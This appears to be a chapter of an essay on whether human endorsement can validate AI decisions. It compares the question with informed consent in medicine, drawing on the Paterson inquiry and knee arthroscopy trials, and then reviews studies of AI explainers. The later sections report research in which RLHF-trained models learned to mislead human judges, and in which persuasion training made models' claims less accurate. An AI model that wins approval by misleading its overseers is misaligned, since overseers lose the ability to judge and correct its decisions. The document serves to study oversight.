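An endorsement standard needs a way to recognise decisions that its endorsers can't understand, and a rule for handling them. The four abilities are a reasonable starting point. An official may be able to repeat an AI's account of a new banking rule but have no idea what would make the rule bad. She can communicate a choice, and perhaps pass a quiz, but she can't reason about the options.

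Someone other than the AI should assess the person's capacity before she answers. Otherwise, people may question it only when she says no. Doctors can wait for a sedative to wear off and ask again, but they do not lower the requirement just so that a patient can meet it. Developers should likewise try a better explanation or a more knowledgeable endorser before giving up.

Some of medicine's substitutes for patient consent apply to AI better than others. People could write something like an advance directive by setting limits they do understand, such as forbidding an AI to carry out irreversible plans. Like patients' directives, these limits won't anticipate everything. Surrogates are harder to find, because an unconscious patient has relatives who can understand the decision, whereas some AI decisions may be too difficult for any human to understand. Another AI could act as surrogate, but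 people would need evidence other than their own endorsement that it was reliable.

Emergency powers would have to be limited to preventing harm that can't wait, and last only until someone can take over. Most AI plans are less urgent than medical emergencies, so the default could be to do nothing. People could still give or withhold something like assent. Their objections would be a reason to stop, but their agreement would not be evidence that the plan was good.

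Medicine's precedent suggests that when people can't understand an AI decision, it should be left to other safeguards rather than settled by their endorsement, much as doctors treating an unconscious patient rely on treatments that trials and regulators have already checked. Without such a rule, people will probably keep approving plans they can't understand, and the record won't distinguish those approvals from informed ones.

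## Finding out whether an endorsed decision was right

Doctors also rely on tested treatments when the patient can consent. When a woman agrees to have her gallbladder removed, her consent makes the operation permissible, but nobody treats it, or the consent of the thousands of patients before her, as evidence that removing gallbladders relieves pain. An endorsement standard that treats people's approval of a decision as evidence that it was right therefore relies on agreement for more than medicine does.

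### Permission and evidence

The philosophers Ruth Faden and Tom Beauchamp distinguished two senses of informed consent in *A History and Theory of Informed Consent* (1986). In the first, a patient consents when she understands what the doctor proposes and intentionally authorises it, without anyone controlling her. In the second, she consents when she and the doctor follow the rules set by a hospital or legal system. A bright 15-year-old may consent to an operation in the first sense even though the rules require a parent's signature, while an adult who signs a form without reading it may satisfy the rules but authorise very little.

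Neither sense requires the treatment to work. A patient can understand everything known about an operation, agree to it freely, sign the right forms, and still not benefit from it.

In *Disclosure as Absolution in Medicine*, Spector-Bagdady and London (2025) apply this point to hospitals that use AI. They accept that consent can make an otherwise illegal or unethical act permissible, but argue that it can't make up for poor evidence. One of their examples is a chatbot that screens people for depression before a therapy appointment, which a patient could reasonably choose to use or avoid. Another is software that warns staff when a patient is at high risk of sepsis, which neither the patient nor the clinician can usually opt out of. In both cases, they think the hospital must have good evidence that the tool is safe, effective and fair before it makes sense to ask whether the choice belongs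 to the patient.

A doctor who has good reason to believe that a diagnostic tool is faulty can't make it acceptable to use by telling the patient and asking her to agree. Spector-Bagdady and London call it misguided to assume that patients can assess such faults or do anything about them. On their account, people able to validate the tool do so first, and then the patient authorises its use. Developers who used endorsement as validation would be skipping the first step and relying on the second to replace it.

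### Operations that patients accepted on false explanations

Ian Paterson worked as a breast surgeon in the English West Midlands, for an NHS trust and at two private hospitals that the company Spire later ran. In 2017 a court convicted him of wounding ten of his private patients, and the Court of Appeal later raised his sentence to 20 years. The *Report of the Independent Inquiry into the Issues raised by Paterson* (2020) draws on evidence from 211 patients and relatives, and identifies the patients only by number.

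Patient 174 found a lump in her breast in the late 1990s. Paterson told her that a biopsy showed nothing wrong but suggested a check-up every six months. At a check-up in the early 2000s he told her she had "pre-cancerous" cells, and after another biopsy he said there were more elsewhere in the breast. He called the situation "a ticking time bomb". She could have more frequent check-ups, or a mastectomy and breast reconstruction. She chose the mastectomy.

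The reconstruction went badly. She was in theatre for more than 13 hours, an ambulance stood by in case she needed intensive care elsewhere, and she had several more operations over the next two years. When stories about Paterson appeared in the media, she asked Spire to review her case and learned that none of her seven operations had been necessary.

Judged only as a consent conversation, this one looks fairly good. Paterson offered her two options, one of them mild, and let her decide. She could have passed a test on what he told her, and if what he said was true, her choice was reasonable. Someone checking the quality of her consent from a recording would probably have been satisfied.

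She had agreed to the removal of a dangerous breast, so in Faden and Beauchamp's first sense she hadn't authorised what Paterson did. Other patients had less of a choice. Patient 15 went to him with a lump, and he told her it was cancer and had to come out urgently. Years later, a consultant told her that she had never had breast cancer. Patient 352 couldn't feel the lump that Paterson said he had found, so she asked for a second opinion. He eventually agreed, but the appointment turned out to be with him.

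Paterson also performed what he called cleavage-sparing mastectomies, in which he left some breast tissue behind. This was not a recognised operation, and for women with cancer it could raise the risk of the disease returning. He told the inquiry that he had always regarded it as completely removing the glandular tissue, with a better cosmetic result. Perhaps he believed that at first, but he apparently did about 42 more after his managers told him to stop.

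The evidence is limited because the inquiry heard from people who came forward, a small fraction of the thousands he treated, and didn't investigate each account. About a tenth of them had learned from a later review that their treatment was appropriate, and some still thought highly of him. But the inquiry also had Spire's review of patients' records and evidence from consultants who had re-examined his cases. More than 30 of the private patients who spoke to the inquiry had learned from Spire that their surgery was unnecessary.

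### Who noticed

Paterson's colleagues noticed problems with his surgery long before most of his patients did. An oncologist at the NHS trust raised concerns in 2003 about the tissue he was leaving behind. The trust investigated but didn't act on everything it found. A new breast surgeon and two oncologists raised concerns again in 2007, and that December six colleagues wrote to the chief executive. The trust told Paterson to stop the cleavage-sparing operations but let him keep operating. It suspended him in 2011, after a new chief executive spoke to an oncologist and to worried patients.

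These warnings were mainly about incomplete mastectomies. Paterson's needless operations, most of them private, took longer to emerge. The colleagues who had complained to the trust did not complain to Spire, and one of them assumed that the trust had told Spire everything. In October 2011 a group of consultants told the director of one of the private hospitals that patients with normal scans were having unnecessary surgery, and that Paterson's letters to their family doctors suggested serious abnormalities. Nearly all patients found out that something was wrong only when a hospital called them back.

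The figures that Spire routinely collected did not show a problem. A hospital manager told the Paterson Inquiry that Paterson's patients looked normal on measures such as infections, returns to the operating theatre and complaints. The inquiry thought this unsurprising, because many of the patients had not been ill.

Operating on healthy people can make a surgeon look unusually good. Suppose he treats 100 women with breast cancer, and 80 are alive five years later. If he also operates on 50 women who have no cancer, and 49 are alive after five years, his survival rate rises from 80% to 86% (129 of 150). The women without cancer will probably be grateful, since they believe he cured them.

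Paterson gained more patients because earlier ones were grateful to him. Family doctors recommended him as the best surgeon in the area, as did patients' friends and relatives. When one patient asked her doctor whether she should get a second opinion, the doctor replied that Paterson was the surgeon she would want for herself. The number of people who trusted him was poor evidence about the quality of his work, because most of them were relying on one another or on what he had told them.

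The trust's managers made a different mistake. Sir Ian Kennedy, who reviewed the case for the trust in 2013, thought they had become obsessed with whether cancer was more likely to return in Paterson's patients. *Hundreds of breast cancer patients kept in the dark by hospital trust*, in The Independent, reports his point that they had grounds to intervene from the start, because women who agreed to a full mastectomy had not agreed to a partial one. The managers were waiting for evidence that the operation was harmful when they already knew that the patients hadn't authorised it, and either would have been enough reason to stop Paterson. An endorsement standard could likewise stop some bad decisions before anyone knows how they turn out, if people check what the endorsers thought they were approving.

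The inquiry recommended giving patients time to reflect before they consent, according to Clarke Willmott's *Inquiry report published into Ian Paterson, Breast Surgeon*. That might have helped the women Paterson rushed into surgery, but it would have done little for patient 174, who could have reflected for a month and still believed that she had pre-cancerous cells.

### An operation that surgeons believed in

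Paterson gave his patients false explanations, and informed oversight would require them to know everything he knew. Someone who favours an endorsement standard could therefore fairly object that his patients are the wrong test. That objection is harder to make about the history of knee surgery, because the surgeons seem to have been sincere.

Osteoarthritis wears away the cartilage in a joint and makes it painful. For many years surgeons treated it in the knee by arthroscopy, working through small cuts with a camera and thin instruments. They washed out the joint (lavage) and sometimes also trimmed damaged tissue (debridement). *Placebo in Surgical Research* reports about 650,000 of these operations a year at roughly $5,000 each, or more than $3 billion a year. It was unclear how the surgery could relieve pain, and there was no evidence that it cured or slowed the disease.

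Bruce Moseley and colleagues tested the operation in a trial published in 2002. Of 324 suitable patients, 56% agreed to take part. The researchers told them that they might receive only a placebo operation, which would do nothing for their arthritis. They then randomly assigned the participants to debridement, lavage, or the placebo.

The placebo had to be convincing. *How do pilot and feasibility studies inform randomised placebo-controlled trials in surgery?* describes how the researchers had practised it in a pilot study of ten patients. The surgeon made three cuts but put no instruments into the knee. He moved the leg about, asked for instruments, and splashed salt water to imitate the real procedure. The hospital's notes did not show which operation a patient had received.

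Two years after surgery in the main trial, patients rated their pain from 0 to 100, with 100 the worst. *Placebo-Controlled Trials in Surgery* gives the averages as 51.4 after debridement, 53.7 after lavage and 51.6 after the placebo. Neither operation did better than the placebo cuts alone, and *User's guide to the orthopaedic literature* adds that this was true of both pain and function throughout the trial.

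All three groups improved, however, which helps explain how surgeons could believe in the operation for so long. A surgeon who saw his patients before and after arthroscopy would have seen many of them get better, and the patients would have correctly told him so. Some of the improvement may have come from expecting to improve, and some from timing, because people tend to seek surgery when their pain is at its worst, and such pain often eases even without treatment. The trial had no untreated group, so it can't separate these explanations, but both would mislead anyone who only compared patients before and after surgery.

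The trial took place at one centre with one surgeon, and *Developing a placebo-controlled trial in surgery* notes that several researchers questioned whether its results applied elsewhere. A second trial, by Kirkley and colleagues in 2008, supported the first trial's results. According to *Evaluation of the changes in incidence and patient age of knee arthroscopy*, guidelines then stopped recommending arthroscopy for patients with established osteoarthritis, and surgeons began doing fewer of these operations. The guidelines still recommended it for some other knee problems, such as a torn meniscus in a knee with only mild arthritis.

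Patients who had this surgery before 2002 could have given excellent consent. Suppose a surgeon told a man with a painful knee about the risks and alternatives, and said he honestly believed that most patients felt better afterwards. The man repeated it all correctly, thought about it for a week, and agreed. His consent was valid in both of Faden and Beauchamp's senses, and an overseer who knew everything the surgeon knew would also have endorsed the operation. Shah and colleagues would class this as a mistake rather than misalignment, but the surgery was still useless, and hundreds of thousands of endorsements a year had not revealed that.

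### What each of medicine's checks can catch

Medicine has several ways to find out whether a treatment is right, and none depends mainly on patients' agreement. Not all of them would have caught both errors.

| Check | Paterson's needless operations | Arthroscopy for knee osteoarthritis |
|---|---|---|
| Controlled trials | No. A trial can show that mastectomy helps women with cancer, but not that a particular woman has cancer | Yes, if the comparison group has a convincing placebo |
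| Licensing | Unlikely. He was a qualified surgeon | Unlikely. Regulators require trials of new drugs, but usually not of operations |
| Peer review | Yes, if colleagues see the scans and tissue samples themselves | Unlikely, if colleagues share the mistaken belief |
| Outcome audit | Only if it counts operations on people who didn't need them | Unlikely without a comparison group, because patients improved |
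| Liability | Yes, but only after somebody discovers the harm | Unlikely while most surgeons recommend the operation |
| Withdrawal of consent | Only if the patient comes to doubt the diagnosis, and too late once the breast is gone | Unlikely, because the operation is soon over and patients feel better |

Controlled trials and peer review are the most useful checks in the table, and they catch different errors. A trial tests a general claim, such as whether lavage relieves pain. Without trials, a hospital would have gone on washing out knees, however good its peer review. Peer review can test whether the doctor has the facts of one case right, so a hospital without it could still employ Paterson even if its trial evidence were perfect.

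Peer review of Paterson was largely a formality. A team of specialists was supposed to discuss each cancer patient's treatment. Just under half of the witnesses who mentioned these teams told the Paterson Inquiry that no meaningful meetings took place at one of the private hospitals. When there was a meeting, usually only Paterson and his nurse attended, though he disputed this. At the NHS trust the team did meet, but he dominated it. The trust also wrote to Spire every year to confirm that his appraisal had been satisfactory. Colleagues also had reasons to keep quiet. One pathologist who signed the 2007 letter belonged to a partnership that did Paterson's private work, and Paterson stopped sending work to the partnership.

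Liability came last. Irwin Mitchell's *Ian Paterson lawyers welcome findings of inquiry into disgraced breast surgeon* reports that £37 million was set aside for private patients. Patient 174, who received compensation, said, "I would rather have a breast." The threat of having to pay compensation can still make hospitals more careful beforehand. But it works on people who expect to be found out, and the inquiry described Paterson as reckless even when he knew that others were watching him.

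Patient Safety Learning lists a recommendation that hospitals should suspend a professional if an investigation finds any perceived risk to patients, and should warn his other employers. The UK government accepted most of the inquiry's recommendations. Suspension before anyone has proved harm is hard on a surgeon who turns out to be innocent, but waiting for proof could expose patients to harm. Pausing an AI system on the same basis would be less unfair, but people would lose whatever good it was doing.

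Paterson was eventually exposed by evidence he hadn't written himself. His notes and letters supported the operations, so an auditor who read only those could have approved them. Anyone who looked at the scans and laboratory results could see that they contradicted him. A consultant who later reviewed his cases said he had misrepresented the results so blatantly that a single set of his notes was enough to show it.

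An AI writes its own explanation, just as Paterson wrote his own notes. People who check an endorsed decision should therefore start from the evidence the AI used, and someone other than the AI should keep that evidence. A temporary worker at one of Paterson's private hospitals said a nurse had told her to destroy patients' notes. She thought she had destroyed 20 to 50 sets, so some patients may never learn whether their operations were right.

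Some AI decisions would also suit a controlled trial. A city could try an AI's new layout for ambulance stations in half of its districts, chosen at random, and compare response times with those in the other half. The knee trial is a good reason to insist on this comparison, because response times might have improved even without the new layout. But nobody can run a trial of a decision that happens once and can't be reversed, such as building a bridge. People would then have to rely more on independent reviewers, who may not understand the decision either.

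### How much one endorsement adds

Endorsement can still provide some evidence. How much depends on how often people approve bad proposals as well as good ones.

Suppose that 900 of an AI's 1,000 proposals are good, and that people endorse 95% of the good ones. If they also endorse 85% of the bad ones, their endorsement is very weak evidence that a proposal is good, because it raises the probability only from 90% to about 91%. It would be much stronger evidence if they endorsed only 30% of the bad ones, since the probability would then rise to about 97%.

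| | They endorse 85% of bad proposals | They endorse 30% of bad proposals |
|---|---|---|
| Good proposals endorsed (out of 900) | 855 | 855 |
| Bad proposals endorsed (out of 100) | 85 | 30 |
| Endorsed proposals that are good | 91% | 97% |
| Rejected proposals that are bad | 25% | 61% |

A proposal has a 90% chance of being good before anyone endorses it. In the first column, an endorsement raises that chance only to 91%, so asking for one is hardly worthwhile.

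The same calculation is easier to follow with odds. The odds that a proposal is good start at 9 to 1. An endorsement multiplies them by the endorsement rate for good proposals divided by the rate for bad ones. With the less careful endorsers, that is 0.95 ÷ 0.85, or about 1.12, which raises the odds to about 10 to 1. With the more careful ones, it is 0.95 ÷ 0.30, or about 3.2, which raises them to more than 28 to 1. If people endorsed good and bad proposals equally often, an endorsement wouldn't change the odds. This may have been nearly true of the knee patients, because an honest surgeon would have described a useless operation and a useful one in much the same way.

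Even a careless endorser's rejection is some evidence that a proposal is bad. In the first column, a rejected proposal has a 25% chance of being bad, up from the original 10%. Developers should therefore investigate rejections instead of assuming the explanation failed.

Asking more people helps only if they make different mistakes. If ten of the less careful endorsers judged a proposal independently and all approved it, the chance that it was good would rise to about 96%, nearly as high as after one endorsement from a careful person. But ten people who hear the same misleading explanation will tend to make the same mistake, so the later approvals may add almost no evidence to the first.

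A developer can't tell from the overall approval rate whether endorsers are careful or careless. The careless ones approve 94% of all proposals and the careful ones 88.5%, so a developer who wanted high approval would prefer the careless ones. To tell them apart, the developer needs evidence besides the endorsements themselves, such as the test for deference, in which the AI recommends plainly worse options, or experiments in which the researchers already know the right answers.

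The 85% and 30% are only illustrations, and the medical cases don't provide the missing rates either. The inquiry heard mostly from people who had gone ahead with Paterson's treatment, so nobody knows how many others refused.

### Questions that only people can answer

So far, "good" has meant something that a trial or a laboratory could confirm. Sophie Bridgers and her colleagues, who work on combining human and AI judgement in oversight, make an argument for cases where no such test exists. They argue that something is a human value only if humans hold it. If no human would endorse an AI's action, even under the best conditions for judging it, then the action is by definition not in line with human values. On this view, there is no separate fact about human values that a human verdict could get wrong, so asking for external validation would make no sense.

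This seems right, though incomplete, and it gives people a permanent place in judging AI decisions, however capable AI becomes. Bridgers and her colleagues accept that time pressure, lack of expertise and bad incentives can lead people to misjudge their own values or what those values imply. They originally described humans as more accurate about values by definition, but after a critic objected, they conceded that "accuracy" was misleading. They preferred to call humans the source of information about human values, even if that information is hard to get.

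They imagine a group of people writing a set of principles for an AI. The group answers questions, and the AI drafts the principles and shows how they would apply in specific situations. The group criticises the draft, and the AI points out where the criticisms contradict earlier answers. People might well end up closer to what they really value than if they had simply voted on the first draft. Their critic doubted that this would be enough, because people's conclusions can depend on things as arbitrary as what they happen to have read.

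The argument implies that an action is not aligned if nobody would endorse it under the best conditions. That isn't enough to support an endorsement standard, because developers would collect endorsements given under ordinary conditions, and the argument doesn't imply that an action endorsed under those conditions is aligned.

One medical decision shows how much the definition can settle. Paterson told patient 53, who was treated in the NHS, that a biopsy had found cancer. She could have the lump removed and then have chemotherapy, or have a mastectomy, which he said was more likely to get rid of all the cancer. She chose the mastectomy. Her decision depended on at least four questions.

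| Question | What could answer it |
|---|---|
| Does she have cancer? | A tissue sample that an independent pathologist examines |
| How much more likely is a mastectomy to remove all the cancer? | Trials and the records of earlier patients |
| Will this surgeon remove the whole breast? | A colleague who watches him, or a scan afterwards |
| Is the better chance worth losing a breast for? | Her own judgement |

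Bridgers and her colleagues are right about the fourth question. If the patient would rather lose a breast than have chemotherapy and worry about cancer coming back, no trial could show that she is wrong. Another woman with the same tumour could reasonably choose the opposite. The patient's endorsement doesn't settle the first three questions, because she could only believe what she was told about them.

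Her answer to the fourth question also depends on the answer to the second. A woman might give up a breast to raise her chances by 20 percentage points but not by one, and she can't tell from the word "higher" which she is being offered. So even her part of the decision required a fact that somebody else had to check.

She died of secondary cancer five years later. Her family wonders whether Paterson left tissue behind, and her medical records don't contain enough detail to settle it.

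Some questions remain hard even when all the facts are available. Cox (2026), in *Hardwiring Hercules?*, discusses normative uncertainty, which means not knowing what one ought to do. Her example is a self-driving car that must hit either one person or five. The car's sensors might establish almost exactly how much damage each choice would cause, but a person who knew this could still be unsure which way the car should turn. Cox describes this as the part of our uncertainty that a machine can't resolve. A patient can be unsure in the same way, and her signature on the consent form may not show how close the decision was. Recording only yes or no would lose the same information about endorsements of AI decisions, so an endorsement standard should let people say they are undecided.

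The ambulance plan, like the mastectomy, raises both a factual question and a question of values. The city can test whether response times will get longer in the eastern districts. People, including those who would be waiting, have to decide whether the money saved is worth an extra two minutes' wait there. If the AI asks an official to approve the whole plan, nobody can tell from her approval whether she accepted the delay or didn't believe there would be one. The city could instead ask people beforehand how long a delay they would accept for a given saving, and have someone other than the AI estimate the delay. This is harder when facts and values are difficult to separate, for instance when people disagree about what should count as harm.

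The best conditions for judging an action presumably include knowing the relevant facts. Under those conditions, patient 174 would have known the mastectomy was unnecessary and would almost certainly have refused it. The definition relies on that judgment, which is the opposite of the endorsement she actually gave. Asking her again could not have revealed the difference, but a pathologist who looked at the samples might have discovered it.

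## What happens when an AI does the explaining

In most of the cases so far, a person did the explaining, so the predictions about AI rested on analogy. Researchers have also had language models explain operations to patients, answer medical questions, argue with people about politics and help them check facts. These studies test some of the predictions directly. Most of the models are now out of date, so the results are a better guide to how people treat an AI's explanations than to what the best current systems can explain.

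### Handing the consent conversation to an AI

Consent-GPT is a proposed AI system that would talk to patients about their operations in the weeks beforehand. In *When Is It Safe to Introduce an AI System Into Healthcare?*, Allen, Wilkinson and Savulescu (2025) imagine a hospital deciding whether to adopt it. The woman with gallstones could open it on her phone at midnight, ask about bile duct injuries, and come back the next day with another question. Her surgeon would get a transcript. The system would give information and answer questions, and in some versions it would also assess her understanding and record her decision. No such tool had market approval when the paper was written.

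The case for having an AI do the explaining is largely about time. Allen, Hannikainen and colleagues (2025), in *Is Consent-GPT valid?*, cite a survey of 550 British surgeons in which 49% finished their consent discussions within ten minutes. *Empowering Patient Autonomy* adds that an AI could explain in the patient's own language and reduce variation in the risks patients hear about, which can differ even when the surgeon is the same.

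Allen and colleagues asked 376 members of the British public whether consent obtained this way would be valid. Participants read about Robin, a patient who needed gallbladder surgery. They all read the same conversation about risks, benefits and alternatives, which GPT-4 had written, but some thought Robin had talked to Consent-GPT, some to a junior doctor, and some to the surgeon who would operate. In every version, the surgeon checked the paperwork before the operation.

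| | Consent-GPT | Junior doctor | Treating surgeon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 121 | 131 | 124 |
| Agreed that the consent was valid | 88% | 96% | 98% |
| Would have been satisfied with the process | 60% | 93% | 97% |
| Robin may sue over a complication the explainer mentioned (median, 0–100) | 20 | 10 | 10 |
| Robin may sue over a complication the explainer did not mention (median, 0–100) | 81 | 71 | 75 |

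Most people in each group accepted the consent as valid, but satisfaction was more than 30 points lower when they thought an AI had spoken the same words. This was even though Robin, in the story, could use the app for two weeks and had only ten minutes with either doctor, on the morning of surgery. Failing to mention the complication affected blame much more than whether an AI or a doctor did the explaining.

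The study suggests that people's approval of an explanation depends a good deal on who they think is giving it. Its participants were judging someone else's consent, though, and it did not test how much a patient would learn.

### Whether patients must know about the AI

If patients judge the same words less favourably when they know an AI is involved, a doctor has a reason not to tell them. *Informed Consent and Medical Artificial Intelligence* (Cohen, 2020) describes a doctor who carefully explains prostate surgery to a patient and recommends it, but does not mention that she based the recommendation on an AI system's analysis of his health record. On Cohen's reading of American case law, doctors are generally not liable for leaving this out. He thought courts might decide differently, though he was not certain, if the patient had asked, if the system was especially opaque, if it had an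 unusually large role in the decision, or if it was used to cut costs rather than improve care.

Some states have since passed disclosure laws. California's Assembly Bill 3030, in force since 2025, requires health facilities to label messages about a patient's clinical information when generative AI wrote them, unless a licensed professional has read and reviewed them. The Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, in force since January 2026, requires providers to tell patients when they use AI in connection with their treatment. In states without such a law, Cohen's reading probably still holds.

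Allen, Wilkinson and Savulescu expected Consent-GPT to count as a high-risk system under the EU's AI Act, which would require transparency and human oversight from August 2026. The EU has since postponed its duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028, as the National Law Review reported in July 2026.

A notice that AI was involved leaves out most of what the prostate patient would want to know, such as whether the system had compared surgery with active surveillance for men like him and how often its recommendations had turned out well. The notice might lead him to trust the recommendation more or less, but it wouldn't give him a better reason to do either.

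### What patients learn from an AI

*Enhancing Patients' Informed Consent Through AI* (Dababneh, Hébert and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 33 studies published between 2020 and 2025. Only five involved an AI in obtaining consent. The rest mostly graded text written by language models, and the models usually did well. When Kirchner and colleagues had a model rewrite 20 consent documents, the average reading level fell from about eleventh grade to sixth. But Abou-Abdallah and colleagues found that ChatGPT's simplified answers about ear, nose and throat surgery, though 43.6% more readable, were 11.6% lower in quality. Kienzle and colleagues found that 37% of the references ChatGPT supplied did not exist.

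Randomised trials with patients are more informative about comprehension, but few exist. Aydin and colleagues (2023) compared patients in Turkey who could question GPT-3 about an examination of the heart arteries with patients who had the usual conversation with a physician. The patients who used GPT-3 understood the risks significantly better, and the two groups were about equally satisfied. This is the best evidence that an AI can improve patients' understanding, and it came from a model that is very weak by current standards.

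Chung and colleagues (2024) had some men in Canada talk to GPT-4 before an appointment about vasectomy. These men's consultations averaged 7.7 minutes, compared with 10.6 for the other men, and doctors rated their understanding at 8.8, compared with 6.7 for the others. But doctors may overrate how much their patients have understood, and a man who has rehearsed the subject with a chatbot may sound better informed than he is.

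*ChatGPT's role in alleviating anxiety in total knee arthroplasty consent process* (Gan, Ouyang and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial in which the AI assisted a physician rather than replacing him. Staff entered patients' questions about knee replacement into GPT-4, and the physician checked and interpreted the answers. Of 60 patients, 55 completed the trial. Those in the ChatGPT group were less anxious after consenting (10.5 against 12.8 on an anxiety scale) and more satisfied with the education they received (4.2 against 3.4 out of 5). Nobody tested what the patients had understood, so they could have been calmer because they got better answers or because they missed the risks.

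Dababneh and colleagues conclude that patients who used AI understood more. Of the three randomised trials whose results they report, only Aydin's supports this with a measure of the patients' own comprehension. Other research has the same weakness. *Artificial intelligence for clinical trial design, conduct, and analysis* describes a survey in which more than 80% of participants reported understanding a cancer trial better after reading GPT-4's summary of the consent form. *Evaluation of a Retrieval-Augmented Generation-Powered Chatbot for Pre-CT Informed Consent* acknowledges that its patients rated their own comprehension and may have rated it too highly because the chatbot was new. The trials of ordinary consent found that most people who misunderstand a trial still report understanding it.

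GPT-4's errors in the cancer summaries occurred when it went beyond the form. Developers can limit such errors by restricting an AI to approved documents. In *RESPECT*, Giorgi, Ryan and Kim (2026) built a research consent assistant this way and found that it retrieved information from the documents very accurately. A participant who relied on it would be fairly safe from invented risks but might not learn about a risk that the documents omit.

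### Telling good answers from poor ones

A patient who can't tell a good answer from a poor one will approve both. In *People over trust AI-generated medical responses*, Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024) had GPT-3 also answer 150 questions that people had asked doctors online. Four physicians placed 56% of the AI's answers in a high-accuracy group and 44% in a low-accuracy group. In the main experiment, 96 members of the public each read ten answers, some from the AI and some from doctors, without knowing the source of each.

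| | AI, high accuracy | AI, low accuracy | Doctors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Felt they understood the answer (out of 5) | 4.58 | 4.48 | 3.97 |
| Called the answer valid | 95% | 87% | 81% |
| Found it trustworthy (out of 5) | 4.26 | 4.06 | 3.85 |
| Would follow its advice (out of 5) | 4.00 | 3.85 | 3.68 |

People felt they understood the AI's poor answers nearly as well as its good ones, and better than the doctors' answers. This strongly supports the prediction that people would feel informed whether or not they were. The result is slightly less worrying because an answer counted as poor if most of the physicians had marked it "maybe" or worse, so some poor answers were incomplete rather than false. The doctors had also written hurriedly, with typing errors, which may explain why people found their answers harder to follow.

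The experiment also provides approval rates for good and bad answers, which the medical cases could not. People approved good answers 95% of the time and bad answers 87% of the time, so one person's approval multiplies the odds that an answer is good by about 1.09, slightly less than the 1.12 for the careless endorsers in the earlier illustration. If people had judged all 150 answers at these rates, about 58% of the approved answers would have been good, compared with 56% of all the answers.

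In another experiment, Shekar and colleagues told 100 people that a doctor, an AI, or a doctor with AI assistance had written the answers. The doctor label increased people's trust in the accurate AI answers but not in the inaccurate ones. Physicians who didn't know who had written an answer rated the AI's about as highly as the doctors', but those who knew rated the AI's lower.

Good answers don't help people who can't use them. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) gave 1,298 people in the UK descriptions of made-up cases of illness. Participants had to say which conditions they suspected and what they would do, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Three groups consulted a language model (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+), and a fourth used whatever they normally would, mostly internet searches and their own knowledge.

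When the researchers gave the models the full descriptions, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right action in 56.3%. People using the same models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right action in fewer than 44.2%. People without a model chose the right action about as often as people with one, and had 1.76 times the odds of naming a relevant condition.

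Some of the loss occurred because users left out relevant information, as they did in the first message of 16 of 30 conversations that Bean and colleagues read closely. Small differences in wording could also greatly change the model's advice. Two people described the symptoms of a bleed around the brain in very similar terms, but one got advice to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

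The rest of the loss came after the models replied. They mentioned a relevant condition in roughly two-thirds to three-quarters of conversations, but users often left it out of their final answers. Of the conditions the models suggested, 34.0% were correct, compared with 38.7% of those users listed, so users' judgement made the list only slightly more accurate.

An official judging an ambulance plan wouldn't have the first problem, because the AI would already have the data and she wouldn't need to describe it. But she would have the second, because she would have to work out which of the AI's suggestions are right.

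### Explainers trained to win approval

The example of the AI with ten truthful presentations of a bad plan implies that training would raise approval without improving the decisions. Wen and colleagues (2024) reported a similar result in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. They used RLHF to train models to answer questions about long passages and to write computer programs, then gave people three to ten minutes to judge each result. Training made the results more convincing but not more likely to be correct. The rate at which people accepted wrong results rose by 24 percentage points for the reading questions and 18 for the programs. Critics who later examined the code argued that faults in the training set-up caused much of the effect, so the experiment is weaker evidence than it first appeared. Its models are also now several generations old.

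An explanation can become more convincing just by getting longer. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers and colleagues (2025) asked people how likely a model's answers were to be correct. Longer explanations made people more confident in the answers, even when the answers were no more accurate. People judged better when the researchers changed the wording to reflect the model's actual confidence, so developers who want honest explanations could do the same.

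Studies of AI persuasion have been much larger. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg and colleagues (2025) had 19 language models discuss political issues with nearly 77,000 people. Training the models to persuade made them up to 51% more persuasive, while tailoring arguments to the individual had a much smaller effect. The methods that increased persuasion also tended to make the models' claims less accurate. *AI Systems Out-Persuade Expert Humans* (Hackenburg et al., June 2026) reported that AI out-persuaded champion debaters and was nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at getting people to donate real money.

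Models may also make a treatment sound more appealing even if no one trained them to sell it. In one of the studies that Dababneh and colleagues reviewed, Gondode and colleagues compared ChatGPT's leaflets on four common pain medications with standard ones. ChatGPT's leaflets were as accurate as the standard ones, but their tone was more positive and less serious.

The evidence supports the prediction about steering, except that tailoring the argument to each person seems to add less than expected. But these experiments didn't measure endorsement of decisions. Political questions often have no correct answer to compare opinions with, and someone deciding whether to give to charity isn't evaluating someone else's decision. A direct test would let an AI choose among truthful presentations of plans whose quality the researchers knew, then compare approval of the good plans with approval of the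 bad ones.

### Explanations, evidence and debate

*Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) came closer to testing an endorsement standard. Bridgers had argued that only people can say what human values are, but this study was about facts. The task was to judge whether 1,918 sentences written by Google's Gemini were accurate. The researchers built an AI fact-checker that searched the web, picked out quotations, reasoned about them and gave a verdict. It was right 87.7% of the time, compared with 75.1% for people working alone.

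The researchers then picked out the sentences the fact-checker was least confident about and gave nine groups different parts of its work. A tenth group had no help. Each group had about 72 people. The results below are for the 280 sentences with the lowest confidence, on which the fact-checker was right only 60.5% of the time.

| What people saw | People's accuracy when the AI was right | People's accuracy when the AI was wrong |
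|---|---|---|
| Nothing from the AI | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results and quotations | 79.3% | 64.0% (no significant change) |
| Search results, quotations, reasoning and verdict | 86% | Significantly worse than with no help |
| Two full cases for opposite verdicts | No significant change | No significant change |

The third row is the most like an endorsement standard, because the AI explained its reasons and people decided whether to accept its conclusion. People in this group were the most accurate when the AI was right and among the least accurate when it was wrong. Deference would produce this pattern, which appeared even though the researchers had warned people that the verdict might be wrong. People who saw only the evidence, without the AI's reasoning or verdict, were more accurate overall (73.3%) than people who had no help (69.3%).

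The fourth row is a simple form of Christiano's arrangement of opposed experts. It prevented deference but didn't help people find the right answer, and Jain and colleagues suspect that people may have ignored it. Other debate experiments have had better results. In Khan and colleagues' *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), two models argued about a story that the human judges could not read. Judges who saw the debate were right 88% of the time, compared with 60% for judges without help. The debaters could quote the story, and software verified the quotations.

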